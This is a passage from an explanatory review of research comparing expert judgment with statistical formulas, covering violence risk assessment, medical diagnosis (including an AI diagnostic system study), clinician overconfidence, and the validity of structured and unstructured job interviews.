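There is little evidence on whether experts improve a formula's predictions by overriding them, and most of it suggests they don't. Lewis Goldberg gave experts a rule that used personality test results to tell psychosis from neurosis with about 70% accuracy, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule alone. In one of Meehl's early studies, counsellors who knew an equation's prediction of a student's grades tended to make it slightly worse. But poor predictors did as well as good ones when they were allowed to use the equation's prediction.

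At the University of Oregon, Robyn Dawes came closer to testing the broken leg. His department had decided to automatically reject graduate applicants who scored below a cutoff. Without telling his colleagues, Dawes passed them any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because applicants with better scores had comparable strengths. This shows that the rule saved the committee some work, but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

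Critics also object that statistics describe groups, while a clinician has to treat a unique person. Grove and Meehl ask what a patient would think of a physician who recommended an operation but refused, on these grounds, to say how often it works or how many people die during it. They admit that a related problem is real, because a person belongs to many groups with different rates. Someone predicting Meehl's chance of dying within a year could start with the rate for white men of 75, then account for his heart valve and his five-mile daily walks. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, most of which will contain too few people to give a reliable rate. But a clinician who relies on experience has the same problem, with fewer cases and no written records.

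A formula may also be less accurate in a new clinic. Grove and Meehl think a formula that is 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. But the average advantage in their own field was only about 10%, and a loss of that size would erase it. They give better practical advice when they suggest tracking the formula's accuracy on a few hundred local cases.

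### Predicting violence

Predictions of violence matter because courts use them in sentencing. In one Texas case, a defendant was sentenced to death after a psychiatrist who had not seen him for 18 years judged him to be at high risk of reoffending.

Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated prisoners' risk. None of the ratings correlated more than .06 with failure on parole in the following year, while a formula using three facts about the prisoner's record correlated .22. The researchers could follow up only the prisoners who were released, which limits the range of the ratings. But the board released 85% of them, so correcting for this would raise .06 to only about .08. The interviewers were better at predicting how serious any new crimes would be (.27), though a record of past heroin use predicted this more accurately (.45).

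Until recently, the broader evidence for structured assessments was weaker than people assumed. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021), Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews, all of which favoured structured assessments. None of the reviews had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment, and 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Many of the studies had treated legal decisions as predictions, although a board may refuse parole for reasons other than risk.

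Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, even after accounting for the quality of the studies. This is some of the best recent support for Meehl's conclusion.

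Clinicians may be able to keep the final decision and still get most of the benefit of a formula. In structured professional judgment, they work through a list of established risk factors and then reach their own conclusion. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, this predicts violence about as well as a formula does. Both approaches still make many errors. In one meta-analysis described there, only 41% of the people classed as high risk by tools for violent offending went on to offend violently.

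### Why doctors do better

Doctors do better in these comparisons than psychologists and parole boards. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested doctors and diagnostic rules on the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, doctors and rules missed a similar proportion of diagnoses among the patients they cleared. The rules missed more in eight comparisons and fewer in two.

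Many of the differences came from how cautious each method was. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung, doctors classed 67% as low risk, and 3.0% of those turned out to have a clot. A rule called PERC cleared only 24% of patients, and 1.3% of those had a clot. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss a clot compared with testing many healthy people. Simply counting correct answers, as much of the older literature does, would hide that choice.

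Many of the doctors also filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more careful than usual. In studies of ankle injuries, doctors often knew that every patient would get an X-ray, so they could safely say that one was unnecessary. When a randomised trial tested the ankle rule in practice, 79% of patients got an X-ray with the rule and 99.6% when doctors decided for themselves.

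*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies comparing doctors with statistical models at predicting how patients will fare. Given one patient who has the outcome and one who does not, a typical model would assign the higher risk to the right patient 73% of the time, and doctors 71%. But in the four studies that compared calibration, the models' probabilities matched the real rates better. Doctors can therefore be good at ranking patients by risk but worse at estimating how large each risk is. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, so a small difference in either direction means little.

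There are good reasons why medicine might differ. A doctor may notice something the formula leaves out, and many diseases produce the regular cues that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result applies when there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and people judge the predictions by their average accuracy. Those conditions don't hold when a doctor has to decide what to ask a patient.

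AI systems can now do some of that work too. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

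Those gaps are far larger than the average gap in Grove's meta-analysis, but Meehl was studying a different question, which was whether clinicians or formulas are better at combining a given set of facts. In this study, the physicians and the system each chose which facts to collect, so the system may have done better because it asked better questions, had more medical knowledge or reasoned better from what it found. The cases were also simulated, which removed any advantage physicians get from seeing a patient.

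### How confidence compares with accuracy

Most of these studies measured only accuracy, which is not enough to show an illusion of validity.

Stuart Oskamp measured both accuracy and confidence in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 people a man's real case history in four instalments. Eight were practising clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated their chance of being right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right on average.

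Between the first instalment and the last, average accuracy rose from 26% to 28% while confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so the judges' overconfidence grew from seven percentage points to 25. The extra material made the man easier to imagine but hardly helped anyone answer the questions. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people are more confident when the evidence is more coherent. However, the study used a single case and included few professionals, and a different patient might have been easier to judge.

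Later studies suggest that clinicians' more confident judgments tend to be slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of .15 between confidence and accuracy. At that correlation, the more confident of two judgments would be the more accurate one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Miller and her colleagues considered this better than the field had assumed. But a correlation can't show whether the clinicians were too confident overall.

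In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) tested whether doctors are less confident when their diagnoses are less accurate. They asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. Accuracy fell from 55% on the easier cases to 6% on the harder ones, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. The study used only four cases, so the exact figures could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

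Ordinary practice does little to correct such confidence. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many psychologists check on their clients years later, or keep written records that would keep them from misremembering their predictions. A prediction can also change the outcome. If staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to become violent and take precautions, a week without violence could mean that they were wrong or that the precautions worked.

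Clinicians who accept the research can still believe that they are exceptions to it. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula, and ask why anyone without a track record should expect to be among them. Even a good record may not show skill. Meehl warned in 1954 that the best clinician in a study might only be the luckiest of several mediocre guessers, and that researchers would have to follow the same clinicians over time to find out.

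## What job interviews predict

Employers can check their predictions more easily than most clinicians can, because the people they hire come to work every day. Researchers measure an interview's validity by correlating interviewers' ratings with later ratings of job performance. Validity depends greatly on whether the interview is structured. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses the questions and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers in a fixed way.

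For over two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the average validity at .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that such estimates were much too high, and revised them to .42 and .19. In the earlier bet between two people, the revision lowers an employer's estimated chance of picking the better worker from 67% to 64% with a structured interview and from 62% to 56% with an unstructured one.

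### Why the estimates fell

Some of the revisions come from newer data, but the main argument is about range restriction. An employer can see only how the people it hired perform, and their interview scores vary less than those of all applicants. This lowers the correlation between interview scores and job performance, so researchers scale it back up. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on interview scores alone, the scores of those hired vary 60% as much as those of all applicants, and the correction raises a small correlation by about 67%.

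However, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, point out that about 80% of validity studies don't work like this. In most studies, researchers try out an interview or test on people who already have the job, and whom the employer chose in some other way. This narrows the range of the new scores only to the extent that the old method and the new one agree. If the two correlate ρ among applicants, then

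u² = 1 − ρ²(1 − w²),

where w is the spread of the old method's scores among the people hired, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, and u is the same fraction for the new scores. For an employer that hired the top half on the old method, w is .60. At a correlation of .5, which is about the highest that Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of selection methods, u is .92. The right correction is then about 9%, not 67%.

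Researchers rarely had the information to calculate the correction for each study. They took the large correction from the few studies that had tested applicants and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used this method themselves and taught it to their students. One of the journal's reviewers asked why they hadn't published their criticism of it 40 years earlier.

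Validity also varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews has a standard deviation of .19 across settings. In about one setting in ten, validity would be below .18, which is no better than the average unstructured interview. For unstructured interviews, the standard deviation is .16, and about one setting in ten would have a validity of roughly zero or less. Some of this variation may come from how people run the interviews. *Structured interviews moving beyond mean validity* notes that some interviewers wait until the end to give their ratings, and that employers differ on whether interviewers may ask follow-up questions. Researchers don't know how much these choices affect validity.

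### How much better structured interviews are

Schmidt himself came to doubt that structuring interviews made much difference. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalysed data from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a meta-analysis of 245 correlations from 86,311 people. The reanalysis used a newer correction for cases in which the employer chose people on something other than the interview. It also adjusted for publication bias, which arises when researchers publish their strong results but not their weak ones.

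| Average validity for job performance | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | .38 |
| Oh and colleagues, before any correction | .27 | .19 |
| Oh and colleagues, corrected | .56 | .56 |
| Oh and colleagues, corrected and adjusted for publication bias | .45 | .56 |
| Sackett and colleagues | .42 | .19 |

By these corrected figures, unstructured interviews are at least as good as structured ones. The correction triples their estimated validity because it is largest for unreliable measures. Two people who interview the same candidate agree less when they choose their own questions, and under this method that lower reliability implies that hiring has removed more of the real differences between candidates.

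The result depends on the assumption that interview scores varied only 68% as much among employees as among applicants. Oh and colleagues accept that range restriction in these studies was mostly indirect. But by the formula above, an employer that hired half its applicants by some other method would get a figure as low as 68% only if that method correlated .92 with the interview. Even two interviewers who rate the same applicants don't agree that closely. Oh and colleagues estimate their agreement at .71 for unstructured interviews and .84 for structured ones. The .56 for unstructured interviews is therefore probably far too high.

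The adjustment for publication bias doesn't need this assumption and is harder to dismiss. It lowers the uncorrected correlation for structured interviews from .27 to .20, almost the same as the .19 for unstructured ones. But the method infers missing studies from a lopsided pattern in the available results, which can have other causes. Structured interviews are probably better, but it's hard to say by how much. An employer may also get the same benefit by holding more interviews, since Schmidt and a colleague had earlier calculated that the average of three or four unstructured interviews is about as valid as one structured interview.

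Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object to the rule in Sackett's revision that researchers should make no correction when they can't estimate the range restriction. The ranking therefore compares corrected figures for some selection methods with uncorrected figures for others, so a difference between two methods may come only from the correction. Bobko and colleagues also object to ranking interviews, which are a method, alongside intelligence, a trait that an interview might partly measure. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these complaints have nothing to do with the rule. Bobko and colleagues have a reasonable point about the ranking, and the rule does leave some validities too low, but that doesn't justify the old practice,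 which overestimated most of them.

*Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, separates performance of a job's core tasks from contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. When the meta-analysis first appeared online, Recruiting News Network told recruiters in *Are Job Interviews Failing Us?* (2024) that the study covered more than 30,000 people and that interviews do not predict performance. But the same article reported that interviews explain about 9% of the variation in performance, which corresponds to a correlation of .30. That is enough to pick the better of two candidates 60% of the time, which is modest but clearly better than chance.

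### What an interview adds to the file

Even a valid interview may be a waste of time if interviewers only notice what the employer already knows. Sackett and colleagues put the average validity of intelligence tests at .31, and Schmidt and Hunter reported that test scores correlate .38 with unstructured interview ratings and .30 with structured ones. For two predictors with validities a and b that correlate ρ with each other, the best combination correlates R with the outcome, where

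R² = (a² + b² − 2abρ)/(1 − ρ²).

With these figures, adding a structured interview to the test raises the validity from .31 to .46, while an unstructured one raises it only to .32.

That is the best case, because it assumes that the employer gives each score the ideal weight. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested what happens when people combine the information in their heads. In their first study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, major and courses. Before they made the prediction, they also received the student's earlier grade average and were told that it was the best statistical predictor. Most also made a prediction about a student they had not met, using only the background information.

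Predictions made without an interview correlated .61 with the actual grades, and predictions made after one correlated only .31. Participants would have reached .65 if they had used only the earlier grades. Dana and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy after interviews to dilution, a tendency to rely less on good information when it is mixed with irrelevant details.

The researchers also tested whether interviewers would notice if the answers were meaningless. Some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions. About half of this second group got honest answers only until a break in the middle of the interview. After the break, the interviewee secretly answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. Some interviewees had worried that the conversation would break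 down, but it never did.

Participants who got these random answers felt they had learned just as much. When asked on a four-point scale whether the interview had provided valuable information for their prediction, they averaged 3.31. Those who got honest answers to the same kind of question averaged 3.00, and those who could ask anything averaged 3.12, but these differences were small enough to be chance. The predictions of participants who got random answers were also no less accurate than those of the others.

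People can fit almost any answer into a coherent story, which Dana and colleagues call sensemaking. They describe a woman who arrived 25 minutes late for a job interview, believing she was five minutes early. The panel offered her the job on the spot, and one member was impressed by how composed she was despite being late. None of the panel's questions revealed the misunderstanding, and the same behaviour could just as easily have made her seem arrogant.

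The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that people overrate them. The first study had only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two semesters, so all the predictions concerned seven grade averages. With seven cases, a correlation of .65 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.2 to .94. Interviews hurt predictions about these students, but other students might have been easier to read. The interviewers were untrained students, and few employers have a predictor as closely related to the outcome as earlier grades are to later ones.

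In the second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight new interviewees, and the interviews no longer made predictions less accurate. Predictions correlated .28 with grades after an interview and .26 without one, while earlier grades alone correlated .37. Viewers again felt they had learned as much from random answers as from honest ones, even though the random interviews were now random from start to finish. When the researchers revealed that half the recordings were random, 19 of the 32 people who had watched a random one guessed that theirs was honest. Overall, viewers classified 66% of the recordings correctly, which is better than chance.

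In the third study, Dana and colleagues described the experiment to another 169 students and asked which kind of interview they would want if they had to make the most accurate predictions. Of these, 57% preferred a random interview to none at all, which is partly reasonable because an interviewer can still see how someone dresses and behaves. But 56% ranked having no interview last, although it had produced the best predictions in the first study. Dana and colleagues also cite work by Highhouse suggesting that human resource executives trust unstructured interviews more than other methods, even when they know that the evidence favours structured assessment.

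### Hiring managers and their confidence

*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, 2016) tested people who make hiring decisions and directly measured their overconfidence in predictions, which is distinct from feeling that an interview was useful. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, the managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better worker. They all saw scores from tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw scores from unstructured interviews. The managers with interview scores chose the better worker less often and were more overconfident.

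In a further experiment, undergraduates did a similar task and bet points on their choices. Those who saw interview scores were again more overconfident, and they lost more of their bets. These experiments come closer to demonstrating the illusion of validity than the meta-analyses do, because the meta-analyses measure only accuracy. The use of managers also answers the complaint that Dana's interviewers were amateurs. But the managers only read the scores and did not meet anyone, so their experiment can't show how much confidence a conversation adds. The profiles also came from people the airline had already hired, so the interview scores may have been less informative than they would be for all applicants.

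The harm in these experiments comes from how people use the interview, which suggests that a formula could use it better. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues tested this more generally in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), a meta-analysis of 17 studies. Predictions correlated .44 with job performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, but only .28 when experts combined it in their heads, even though many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well. This extends Meehl's conclusion about clinicians to hiring.

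Still, .28 is well above zero. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies in which assessors used their own judgment to combine several kinds of evidence about a candidate. Their recommendations were useful predictors of job performance. An employer who likes interviews can therefore keep them, but would usually do better to score each one and use a formula to set how much the score counts.

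### Why experience doesn't correct interviewers

Hiring people for 20 years often doesn't teach managers how good their judgment is. Hillel Einhorn, who had studied the pathologists' ratings of biopsies, and Robin Hogarth explained why in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). Employers see how the people they hire turn out, but not how the people they reject would have done.

Suppose a manager interviews 100 applicants, 60 of whom would do the job well, and hires 20. If the interviews are worthless, the choice is effectively random, and on average 12 of the 20 will do well. The manager sees 12 good decisions and eight mistakes, which seems to show some skill. But 48 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, which is the same 60%. The manager would have to compare the two groups to discover that the interviews added nothing, but can only see how the hired group performs.

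A manager can't tell from one round of hiring whether the interviews are worthless or as good as the average unstructured interview. If ratings and performance follow a normal distribution, an interview with a validity of .19 would raise the average number of good hires in a group of 20 from 12 to 14, and one with a validity of .42 would raise it to 16. But the number typically varies by about two through luck alone.

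Einhorn and Hogarth added that the decision itself can improve the outcome. Suppose the company trains its new employees, and this raises their success rate from 60% to 75%. Then 15 of the 20 random hires will succeed, and the manager may credit the interviews for an improvement that came from the training.

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. According to Dana and colleagues, a 1987 follow-up found no meaningful differences between them and the students the school had accepted at first in drop-out rates, academic performance, clinical performance or honours by the end of medical school and one year of postgraduate training.

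Fifty students are too few to prove that the interviews were worthless. If the rejected applicants' interview ratings were 1.5 standard deviations below those of the accepted ones, and the interviews had a validity of .19, their later performance would be only about 0.29 standard deviations lower. The average of a group of 50 has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, so the follow-up would have missed a difference of that size about half the time. Still, the school had been ready to turn away 50 people who went on to do about as well as their classmates, and it found this out only because of the legislature's order.
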